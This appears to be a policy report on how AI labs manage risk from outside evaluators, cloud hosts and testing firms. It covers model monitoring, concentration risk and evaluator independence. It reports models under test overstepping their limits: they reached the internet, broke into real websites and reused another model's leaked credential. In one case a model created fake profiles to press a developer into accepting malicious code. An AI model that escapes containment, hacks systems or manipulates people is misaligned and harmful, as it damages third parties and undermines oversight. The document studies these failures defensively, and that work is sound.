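OpenAI required this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as its Sol model used tools in tests or in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results). On 7 August it concluded that Astra, a more powerful model then in development, might have critical hacking abilities. It extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. It also cut back standing privileges (permissions that people or programs hold even when they don't need them) and began improving its security logs.

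OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing power the model uses to produce its output. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company did not say what share of its total computing it monitors, so the overall expense is unknown. If an evaluator's three-week test used $50,000 of computing power, monitoring at that rate would add about $10,000, a small cost compared with the damage the model could do if it escaped.

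OpenAI described further changes in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. It now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. If a research model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically. An automatic pause suits a signal this clear, because a model in a sealed environment should not be on the internet. It would be a poor response to a more ambiguous signal, such as a tester working odd hours.

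OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every research job in which a model produces output, and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system breaks down, the models stop too. A lab could apply the same rule to outside users by letting a restricted model answer only while its logging works. An evaluator would lose a few hours of testing in a breakdown, but paying customers would suffer more, and the lab would need to warn them in advance.

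The monitors have already caught one failure of isolation, in which a research model obtained some internet access through a configuration mistake. OpenAI responded by halting the training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, EconoTimes reports. This one catch doesn't show how often the monitors miss, since OpenAI would not know about a model that reached the internet unnoticed.

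OpenAI built most of this to watch its own models in its own research, and it may not scrutinize outsiders as closely. According to EconoTimes, the company monitors "most internal and external uses", but the only uses it says it covers completely are internal. A lab that opens a restricted model to outsiders has at least as much reason to monitor all of their tool use as its own, because it knows less about them and their computers.

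Evaluators need different alert rules, because testing whether a model can hack involves having it attempt many break-ins. An alert for every attempt would be useless. Before the test, the lab and the evaluator could agree on a list of practice computers that the model may attack, so that the monitor raises an alert only when the model tries to reach any other machine. The lab can enforce this while the model runs on the lab's own systems. If the lab has handed over the weights, it depends on whatever records the evaluator keeps and agrees to share.

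## Dependence on a few cloud hosts and testing firms

Several outsiders may depend on the same company, or several labs may depend on the same outsider, so one mistake can do damage in many places. Bank supervisors call this concentration risk, and it can exist within one firm or across a whole industry. A lab can miss it even when it vets and monitors each outsider carefully, because those checks would not reveal it.

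Within one firm, the problem is relying too heavily on one provider. A bank that rents its record-keeping, phone system and backups from the same company could lose all three on the same day. But the bank can see this risk in its own contracts and move the backups elsewhere.

An industry is vulnerable when many firms rely on the same provider, even if none of them relies on it much. If 30 banks each run a tenth of their work on one cloud, each would consider its dependence modest, but an outage would disrupt all 30 at once. A bank can't see this shared risk in its own contracts because it doesn't know what the others have signed. Banks can also spread the risk by trying to protect themselves. If every bank splits its work between the two largest clouds, each depends less on either one, but an outage at either affects every bank.

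### Concentration in the 2023 guidance

The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC wrote very little about either problem in their 2023 guidance, and they never use the word "concentration" in the final text. Their closest phrase, used three times, is "dependency on a single provider for multiple activities". They suggest that a bank consider this dependency when it checks whether a third party could survive disruptions and when it reviews the third party's subcontractors, and that reports to the board cover it where relevant. All three passages concern dependence within one firm or one supply chain. The agencies do not suggest that a bank find out how many other banks use the same provider.

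Some commenters on the 2021 draft wanted more flexibility for banks that deal with concentrated industries, such as cloud computing. Others pointed out that a bank may have no alternative supplier if a dominant one resists its checks. One commenter added that site visits are costly and inefficient when a supplier has many sites, as cloud companies do.

The agencies did not exempt any type of supplier. They pointed to public regulatory disclosures as another source of information, and otherwise repeated their general advice to reduce the risk, accept what remains or consider "making alternative choices". This advice is little help to a bank with three realistic choices of cloud host, all on similar terms, and the bank will almost certainly accept the risk and record its reasons.

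Several commenters also asked the agencies to use their existing legal powers over suppliers the commenters considered "systemically important". The agencies replied that they were keeping the guidance broad, and that it could not address requests that required a change in the law or fell outside their authority. This answer is partly fair, since advice to individual banks can do little about how concentrated a market is. The European Union and the United Kingdom have passed laws to address that problem.

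### The EU and UK lists of critical providers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets financial regulators designate technology suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. Three EU authorities make the designations jointly: one for banking, one for insurance and pensions, and one for securities markets. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes the process. The authorities collected the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, then worked with national supervisors to assess how important each provider was to the financial system, whether it supported critical functions, and how easily firms could replace it. Providers could object before the final decision.

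The registers are the most useful part of this method. Every firm reports its suppliers, so the authorities can count how many firms rely on each supplier, which no single firm could do.

On 18 November 2025 the European Supervisory Authorities published a list of 19 critical providers. Most are large cloud and platform companies, and the list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom (PayTechLaw, *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*). An overseer can demand information from these providers, inspect them and issue recommendations, and the law provides for fines in some circumstances. It is uncertain how much influence this gives Europe over American companies. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that control over cloud providers could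 remain limited, although the list includes some of their EU subsidiaries.

In the UK, the Treasury chooses the critical third parties, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversee them jointly. The first four designations, all of cloud providers, took effect on 13 July 2026. The Treasury added five more companies on 17 November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

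| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Digital Operational Resilience Act | Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 |
| Who designates | Three EU financial authorities | The Treasury |
| Providers so far | 19, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom | Nine: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 |
| Main powers | Information requests, inspections, recommendations, some fines | Scenario tests, incident reports, self-assessments, reviews by outside experts |
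| OpenAI or Anthropic listed? | No | No |

British regulators can set requirements for the providers directly. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* describes a duty to report incidents in phases, both to regulators and to the firms affected. That duty is useful when many firms depend on the same provider, because a provider with 500 customers may be tempted to tell the biggest ones first. But the oversight covers only specific services to the financial sector, and Wraight reports that the government expects the list to stay short.

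Both regimes leave each bank responsible for managing its own suppliers. They are meant to keep financial services running, so their designers worried mostly about breakdowns. Evidence from banks supports that emphasis. About one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began with a third party, and malicious acts made up a fairly small share of major incidents, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026).

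Officials indicated at a Paris conference on 2 December 2026 that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria for the EU list in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). They gave no timetable. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said that AI companies had expressed interest in entering the regime. In the UK, Parliament's Treasury Committee has said that the government may need to designate specific AI firms as finance uses more AI, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

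Designation would do little to protect a restricted model. An overseer would treat the lab as a supplier whose failure could stop banks from working, so it would mainly check whether the models banks use will stay available. It would have little reason to examine a model that the lab has shown only to three evaluators.

The registers would still be worth copying. A lab knows which evaluators, contractors and hosts it uses, but it may not know which of them also work for its competitors. If every lab reported its suppliers to one trusted body, that body could warn them when a single testing firm had access to several labs' unreleased models. The body would have to protect the combined list well, because a thief could use it to choose which company to attack.

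### Which clouds host which labs

A few companies host most of the leading American labs' models, and some of them also own shares in the labs or compete with them. The table lists the main arrangements that the companies announced or the press reported by the end of 2025. Labs often sign such deals, so the sums will have changed since.

| Host | Labs it serves | Stake in those labs | Develops its own models? |
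|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic; OpenAI ($38 billion over seven years) | $8 billion invested in Anthropic | Yes |
| Google | Google DeepMind, its own lab; Anthropic (up to a million AI chips); OpenAI | Investor in Anthropic | Yes |
| Microsoft | OpenAI ($250 billion commitment); Anthropic ($30 billion commitment) | About 27% of OpenAI; up to $5 billion promised to Anthropic | Yes |
| Oracle | OpenAI (reportedly $300 billion over about five years) | None announced | No leading ones |

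These are mostly spending commitments, which are a poor guide to where a lab keeps its weights. A lab may train a model with one host and serve it from another, and some of the money is for data centres not yet built.

Anthropic and OpenAI each have at least three hosts, so each looks reasonably well spread out by the standards of the 2023 guidance. The industry as a whole is much more concentrated, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft each serve both companies, and a serious fault at any of the three could affect both. The four hosts in the table are also the four that the UK designated in July. A bank that uses Claude as a backup for ChatGPT may therefore be relying on the same company's data centres for both models and some of its own systems.

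A cloud host that owns part of a lab has a reason to protect it, because the host's shares would lose value if the lab's best model leaked. But the lab may hesitate to switch hosts or complain publicly about poor security if it will need the host to invest in its next funding round.

A host that is also a rival has a motive to learn how the lab's models work. The dispute over insiders at Anthropic's hosts concerned theft, but a rival could also gain an advantage by less drastic means. When chips are scarce, it has to decide whether the lab or its own researchers get them first. It can also see from the lab's orders roughly when a big training run will start. Encryption offers little protection here because the host can do both without opening a confidential file.

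### How many copies to keep

The usual remedy for depending on one cloud host is to use several. That protects against outages, but it means guarding more copies of the model weights.

To illustrate with invented numbers how the two risks change with the number of hosts, suppose each host is out of service 1% of the time, any one of them could carry the whole load, and each has a 2% chance of leaking the weights in a given year. Suppose also that events at different hosts are independent. The chance that all *n* hosts keep the weights safe for a year is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

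| Hosts with usable weights | Time per year with no host available | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 hours | 2% |
| 2 | 53 minutes | 4% |
| 3 | 32 seconds | 6% |
| 5 | Less than a second | 10% |

The second host saves the lab about 87 hours of downtime but adds about two percentage points of leak risk. That may be worth it for a model that hospitals use. The third host adds almost as much leak risk and saves only about 52 minutes. Even the second host is hard to justify for a restricted model with a few dozen users, who could probably wait until the next day.

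Avoiding outages is not a reason to give a model to more evaluators or customers, since they don't keep the service running. If each recipient has the same 2% yearly chance of a leak, 50 recipients would bring the chance of at least one leak to 64%. To keep that at 10%, the lab would have to cut each recipient's chance from 2% to roughly 0.2%. Most of those recipients would have only a login, and a leak through a login would do less lasting damage than the loss of the weights.

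The calculation treats all recipients as equally safe, which they seldom are. Suppose that four of five recipients each have a 0.5% chance of a leak and the fifth has an 8% chance. The average is still 2%, and the chance of at least one leak is still about 10%. Dropping the weakest recipient cuts that chance to about 2%, while dropping one of the others only cuts it to about 9%. A lab reducing its exposure should therefore start with whichever recipient did worst in its checks, even if that is a prestigious partner.

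More recipients can also be worth the risk. Five evaluators with different skills may find a dangerous flaw that a single evaluator would miss, and a flaw in a model with millions of users could do more harm than a leak of limited access. The lab would have to weigh what the fifth evaluator is likely to find against the extra two percentage points of risk. Nobody has good data on either, but making the comparison at least keeps the lab from adding testers simply because more testing sounds safer.

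The lab can avoid part of the trade-off with hosts by keeping an encrypted copy of the weights with a second host and withholding the key. If the main host fails, the lab releases the key and starts the model on the second host. This takes longer than switching to a host already running the model, perhaps an hour or two instead of seconds. The lab also has to keep the key somewhere the main host's failure can't affect, or it won't be able to decrypt the backup.

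### The test-environment incidents of July and August 2026

In the summer of 2026, several labs disclosed that models under test had broken into real computer systems or used real outside services. Evaluators often test hacking ability by turning off some of a model's safeguards and giving it a practice network to attack. The model is supposed to stay inside that network, but in these incidents it didn't, and people made most of the mistakes that led to this.

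On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) published an account of two sets of incidents at outside testers. OpenAI treats them as separate from the July incident in which one of its models targeted Hugging Face.

One tester, the security company Irregular, told OpenAI on 29 July that models had reached the public internet during tests that were supposed to be cut off from it. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured. In one exercise, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model broke into the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. OpenAI stressed that this involved no sophisticated escape from the test environment. When OpenAI published its account, Irregular's audit was still under way and had found no effect beyond the site's own data.

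The other tester was the UK's AI Security Institute. It had deliberately connected the models to the internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The institute recorded 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved models from another lab. The institute had told the models which systems they could attack but not how they could use the internet, and it considers this omission a possible cause. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that an Anthropic model in the institute's tests created online profiles and used them to press a software developer to accept malicious code, which the developer did not approve.

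The institute began the test on 25 July, noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and contained the activity within about an hour, which is quick by the standards of outside testing. But OpenAI did not hear about it until 3 August, six days after the discovery. Until then, it could not check whether the model was behaving the same way for other testers. A contract requiring notice within hours would have let OpenAI start looking on 28 July.

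Irregular's mistake affected more than one lab. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reached the internet and compromised outside organizations while Irregular was testing them, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). OpenAI names Irregular and says the contractor told it about related incidents involving other labs in the same testing environment. Meta also named Irregular, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and said the contractor had wrongly allowed Meta's model to access the internet. The model was supposed to attack a fictitious company but broke into a real one with the same name on its website. Anthropic had described a misconfigured outside test environment the week before. An Irregular spokesperson said Meta's incident arose from that same problem, according to ComplexDiscovery.

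Other reports repeat the link but add little independent evidence. They include Ofonagoro's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (2026) and the OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated.

These accounts describe a model harming people who had no part in the test, not someone stealing a model. The 2023 guidance is even less useful here than it is for leaks, because a bank's supplier seldom holds something that can break into a stranger's computer by itself.

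### Why the labs shared a tester

ComplexDiscovery describes Irregular as a Tel Aviv company, formerly called Pattern Labs, that raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million. A lab that checked Irregular's finances and client list would have found both reassuring.

Irregular's client list may have made the problem worse. A lab that hears two competitors already use a tester can easily assume that they have examined the tester's systems, and if every lab assumes this, nobody examines them. There is no public evidence that this happened with Irregular. But having three large clients did not prevent a fault that Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organization, described to Semafor as a matter of "basic control measures".

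A shared tester also has advantages. It can run the same exercise on every lab's models, which makes the results comparable. It can use what it learns from a mistake with one client to protect the others. It can also afford better security staff than any of five small firms with a fifth of its income each. If the large tester has a 0.5% yearly chance of a leak and each small one has a 2% chance, a lab is much safer using the large one than using all five.

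When something does go wrong, though, every client has to deal with it in the same week. Irregular paused the affected evaluations, so the labs lost part of their testing capacity just when they most needed to know how their models behaved. Semafor reports that Irregular then cut off internet access for all the models it tests, and did not plan to restore it until it had a new process for containing them. That was sensible, but it means Irregular can't run tests that need a live connection for any of its clients. A lab with no other tester would have to do without the evidence from those tests or delay its release.

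The British institute's tests exposed a less obvious connection between labs. OpenAI reports that in one of the two events involving its model, GPT-5.6 Sol used a login credential that another lab's model had left where anyone could find it. Neither lab could have foreseen this by studying only its own model. A tester who runs several labs' models at the same time therefore needs to isolate them from each other as well as from the internet.

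### When recipients fail together

The 64% figure for 50 recipients assumes that their failures are independent. That assumption fails when recipients share a supplier. For example, if all 50 use the same login service, a thief who breaks into it can reach all of them.

Suppose each recipient still has a 2% chance of a leak in a year, but half of that risk now comes from a supplier they all use. The supplier has a 1% chance of a failure that exposes all of them. If that doesn't happen, each recipient has roughly a 1% chance of a leak through some fault of its own.

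| Recipients | At least one leak, no shared supplier | At least one leak, half the risk shared | Everyone leaks, half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 6% | 1% |
| 50 | 64% | 40% | 1% |

The chance of at least one leak falls. The average stays at one leak a year for 50 recipients, but more of the leaks happen together, which leaves more years with none. For five recipients, the chance that all of them leak at once rises from about one in 300 million, when they are independent, to one in a hundred.

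Whether this is better or worse depends on what the recipients hold. If they all have copies of the same weights, one leak is nearly as bad as 50, and the lab may be better off with the shared supplier. If they are five labs with five different models, losing all five at once is much worse. For example, companies that had to repair their software against stolen hacking models would face several of them in the same week. The shared supplier also lowers the chance of at least one leak only if it replaces some of the existing risk. If it only adds a new risk, that chance rises too.

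A shared supplier also makes a good safety record less informative. If 50 independent recipients go three years without a leak, the lab has 150 recipient-years of evidence that they are fairly safe, but only three years of evidence about the supplier they all use. A supplier with a 1% yearly chance of disaster has a 97% chance of going three years without one, so that record hardly distinguishes it from a much safer supplier.

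Spare hosts lose much of their value in the same way. In the earlier example, a lab with two hosts was without service for 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each host's downtime came from a fault in something they shared, such as the lab's own login system, the lab would be without service for more than nine hours a year, and adding a third and a fourth host would barely reduce that.

A lab can look for these connections by asking its most important outsiders which cloud they use, who manages their logins, and whose software runs their test environments, then comparing the answers. Two evaluators that look independent may rent the same practice network from the same company. The Mercor breach began in a software package that thousands of organizations used, so the lab will never find every connection, but it can find those that someone at each company could name from memory.

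The lab can put at least one safeguard outside the shared supplier's control. The labs that used Irregular depended on it both to keep the test environment closed to the internet and to notice if it was open. Before each test, someone from the lab could run a harmless program inside the environment to try to open an ordinary web page, and the test would start only if the page failed to load. This check takes a few minutes and has to be done every time because a later change to the settings can reopen the connection. It would not have helped the British institute, which wanted its models to have internet access. That kind of test needs a list of permitted sites and equipment that blocks everything else, whatever the model tries.

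A lab can also check its own records, which doesn't depend on the tester. When a model runs on the lab's machines and the tester supplies the practice network, the lab can see what the model tried to do and what responses it got. Anthropic found its cases by searching such records. According to OpenAI, Irregular and the institute found the incidents involving its models, which suggests that OpenAI's own monitoring had not caught them first.

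After the incidents, OpenAI said it would review how it identifies riskier outside tests and assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and what it expects from testers on isolation, monitoring and stopping a test. It also planned to bring together other labs, evaluators and government institutes to improve shared practices. Irregular is writing a paper on how to contain such tests. Matt Fredrikson, who runs Gray Swan, another company that tests leading models, told Semafor that following every existing best practice may no longer be enough.

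Common standards would probably prevent another error like Irregular's, but if every tester adopts the same recommended test environment, a flaw in it will affect every lab that uses those testers. The labs could agree on what a test environment must achieve, such as blocking all outside connections that the test doesn't need, and let testers build it in different ways. That would cost more than one shared design, and small testing firms would need help to pay for it.

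## Evaluators who must be controlled and stay independent

A bank hires most of its third parties to do something it wants done and can judge them by how well they do it. An evaluator, however, may do its best work by showing that a lab's new model is unsafe, which could delay the model's release. The lab still has to control the evaluator, because the evaluator may be using a version without safeguards. But nearly every control that protects the model also gives the lab some influence over what the evaluator finds or how much of it the public hears.

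Labs often describe evaluators much as a bank would describe a supplier. Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a report series from an industry body for leading labs, presents outside assessments as a way to confirm a lab's safety claims, add independence and bring in expertise. The sample contract terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) call the evaluator "Supplier". Evaluators do provide useful services, but when one concludes that a lab's claims are wrong, the lab would rather not publish that finding.

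### How ordinary controls can steer an evaluator

A lab has to vet the people who will use a restricted model, and it will sometimes reject someone for good reasons. But a lab that chooses its own critics can favour lenient ones without asking anyone to be lenient. Evaluators know that they may not be invited back after a harsh report.

Refusing payment only partly protects an evaluator's independence. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that no payment depends on the results. An evaluator that takes no money still needs access, because without it the evaluator has little to publish or show donors. An evaluator can also have much more money at stake than a fee. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is one of four organizations that OpenAI chose in November 2026 to work inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*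 (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

Confidentiality terms protect the model and the lab's trade secrets, and no lab would open a restricted model without them. OpenAI's 2025 sample terms make unreleased models, their answers and any work the evaluator produces with them confidential, and require OpenAI's written approval before the evaluator publishes. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that were published after such a review. But the sample terms do not limit OpenAI to those two grounds for refusing approval. They also define an unreleased model to include unreleased versions. A lab normally doesn't release the version without safeguards, so the results that best show what the model can do could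 stay confidential indefinitely.

A veto also makes favourable reports less informative. Suppose a model has a serious flaw and each of five evaluators independently has an even chance of finding it. All five would miss it only about 3% of the time, so five clean reports would be strong evidence that the model is safe. If the lab can hold back unfavourable reports, a reader might see two clean ones and not know that three other evaluators took part.

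Some confidentiality measures don't give the lab power over the evaluator's conclusions, because the evaluator runs them. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, from public to siloed within the organization. Restricting who can see information makes a leak less likely without requiring the lab to approve METR's conclusions.

A lab that monitors evaluators by recording every query can spot a stolen login, but it also gets a copy of their test. If the questions end up in training data, the next model may score better without being any safer. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster, keeps some of its questions entirely private and regularly compares models' scores on those with their scores on the rest. To prevent developers from training a model to pass particular questions, it also withholds its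 answers from them and reports only summary scores.

The comparison needs a fairly large private set. Suppose the shared and private sets are equally hard, and a model gets 80% of 200 shared questions right but only 60% of 200 private ones. The standard error of the difference is √(0.8 × 0.2/200 + 0.6 × 0.4/200), or about 4.5 percentage points, so a 20-point gap is very unlikely to be chance. With only 30 private questions, the standard error would be more than nine points, and the same gap would suggest a real difference but not establish one.

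Private questions also stay private only if the lab doesn't keep them. OpenAI has offered evaluators "zero-data retention", under which it stores neither their queries nor the model's answers. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said this is not always possible for new models before release. A lab worried about leaks also has good reason to want those records.

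A lab that can suspend an evaluator's access on suspicion of theft can also suspend it because the evaluator found something embarrassing, and nobody outside would know the reason. Even an honest mistake does damage, because a three-day suspension takes too much time from an evaluator who has two weeks to test a model. A contract could at least require the lab to extend the test by the number of days lost if its suspicion proves wrong.

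### What evaluators ask for and what they get

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organizations, has published a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum operating conditions. SecureBio, which helped write it, says that it asks for access to versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, and that it states in its public reports when access was insufficient. It discloses its funding and other conflicts of interest, and chooses its own methods. Developers may see a report in advance and ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they may not have results removed for being unfavourable. If SecureBio removes something, it says whether this materially affects its conclusions.

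AEF-1 is voluntary, so a lab can refuse its terms and look for a less demanding evaluator. Its main use for now may be disclosure. If each evaluator reports its working conditions under the same headings, readers can tell a thorough examination from a quick look.

A lab and its evaluators could agree on levels of access before anyone knows the results. For example, evaluators could get a plain query interface for a minor update, and access to the model's internal workings and full documentation when a new model is far more capable than its predecessor. Agreeing in advance would make it harder for the lab to grant less access when it expects unfavorable results.

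METR's experience suggests that the depth of an evaluator's access matters. For a report published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence. The companies could decide which of that evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to METR's posts collected in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR credits this access with letting it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

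The value of outside testing also depends on when it happens and how long it lasts. In 2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its longest period of continuous outside testing before a release was between two and three weeks. Even a longer test just before release can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, adds that many risks depend on a lab's procedures as much as on the model. For example, an outsider who only sends queries can't tell whether anyone reads the lab's alerts.

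In September 2026, after the attack, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce, a non-profit that studies how models behave. The table compares OpenAI's 2025 arrangements with two of the pilots, using Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo's terms as quoted by Mowshowitz.

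| | OpenAI in 2025 | Transluce pilot | Apollo Research pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Longest test over two weeks | Six weeks | Four months |
| Access | Mostly queries, sometimes without safeguards or with the model's reasoning | A handful of models with their reasoning, selected internal tests and many past transcripts | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Who controls the report | OpenAI has the final say on its own summaries and must approve evaluators' reports | Transluce | Apollo Research |
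| Limits on publication | Nothing confidential without written permission | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models | OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Both pilots are a clear improvement on the 2025 terms. Transluce will also give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes to that committee. But the ban on publishing results about internal-only models covers the models that outsiders know least about. If Transluce finds that such a model deceives its users, it will tell the committee but can't publish the finding.

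Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Critics make the same point in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organizations over time.

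The most restrictive of Apollo's terms govern contact with OpenAI employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. They also can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. The rule protects OpenAI if the engineer is mistaken, but it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation if the engineer is right. Apollo may then say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm a point and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

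### The dismissals at OpenAI

A lab can also affect an evaluation through its own employees, since evaluators learn much from them. Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. METR had published a detailed report in late August.

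OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement carried by ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. OpenAI has not said publicly what the violations were, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the investigation.

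The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies published on 8 October. They write that the investigation was unprecedented, that the company was developing its policies as it went along, and that Korbak made every effort to follow those policies as they then stood.

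The letter explains the other two cases differently. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, and says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says that she asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it, that the department failed to do so, and that she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. All three deny leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

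The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons that it can't disclose without exposing private or confidential information. The researchers have given much more detail, but they have an obvious interest in how people see their conduct. No outside body has published a review of the evidence. It is also possible that Korbak broke a rule that was unclear.

An employee who sees METR's main contact lose his job may answer the next evaluator's questions more cautiously, whatever the real reason. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* has a section on protecting people from retaliation, which may reassure someone who makes a formal complaint. But evaluators get most of what they need, such as which log to look at or why a test failed, from ordinary conversation.

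Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or sharply reduce outside auditors' access. The work with METR has continued, and in November OpenAI announced plans for METR to assess its largest reinforcement learning run, with freedom to set its own priorities within it. The researchers had also asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside organizations. A list of approved contacts is clear, but it may leave out the engineer who knows about the problem. A lab could instead let evaluators talk to anyone about the agreed subjects and list the few topics that are off limits, so employees would know in advance which conversations are safe.

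### Testing inside the lab

Several remedies are meant to protect the model without giving the lab control over the findings. The most promising is to bring evaluators into the lab's offices, where they use its computers and take little away. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that this allows both deeper access and stronger physical security. Evaluators in the office never need their own copies of answers, which a remote evaluator might leave on a badly protected laptop.

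In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. During July and August, METR and another research organization, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. Even on site, they couldn't query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

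Evaluators in the office will also see things unrelated to their work. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising them, separating them from other projects, limiting what they take away, and requiring cooling-off periods by contract. A cooling-off period could stop an evaluator from taking secrets straight to a rival, or from going easy on a lab in the hope of a job there. Supervision needs more care because, while a guard who checks bags doesn't affect the findings, a manager who sits in on every interview probably does.

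Some evaluators want to work directly with the model weights. The forum post *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* proposes doing this in secure rooms like those intelligence agencies use. Visitors hand over their phones, guards control the entrance, and staff regularly search the room for hidden devices. If the room's computers have no outside connection, copying the weights becomes very difficult. The guards don't need to know what the evaluator is testing, so this protects independence better than reading every query. However, it is slow and expensive, and a room without a connection can't be used to test how a model behaves on the internet.

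### Logs and publication terms

For remote tests, a neutral body could keep the records. The lab's software would check each query automatically for signs of theft, and the lab would store only a basic usage log. The software would encrypt the full queries and answers so that only the neutral body could read them, then delete the readable copy. If the lab suspected a leak, it would ask the body to open the records for particular hours, and it would tell the evaluator about the request.

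A lab could still read the test under this arrangement. The queries pass through the lab's machines in readable form, so it could secretly keep a copy unless the evaluator had some way to check the software. But the lab would have to break an agreement to do so, whereas with ordinary logs an employee only has to open a file. Labs would also have to vet the neutral body.

Publication terms are easier to fix, so there is less excuse for leaving them vague. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on a narrow right for the developer to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether a redaction affects the conclusions. Someone outside the project could decide disputed cases. Without these safeguards, a lab can call almost anything about an unreleased model sensitive.

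Labs have a fair claim to some delay. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). If an evaluator discovers how to get past a model's safeguards, publishing the method immediately would help criminals. But an open-ended delay would let the lab block publication altogether. The contract could give the lab, for example, 60 days, after which the evaluator could report that the safeguards failed but leave out any details that would still be dangerous.

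### Evaluators a lab cannot dismiss

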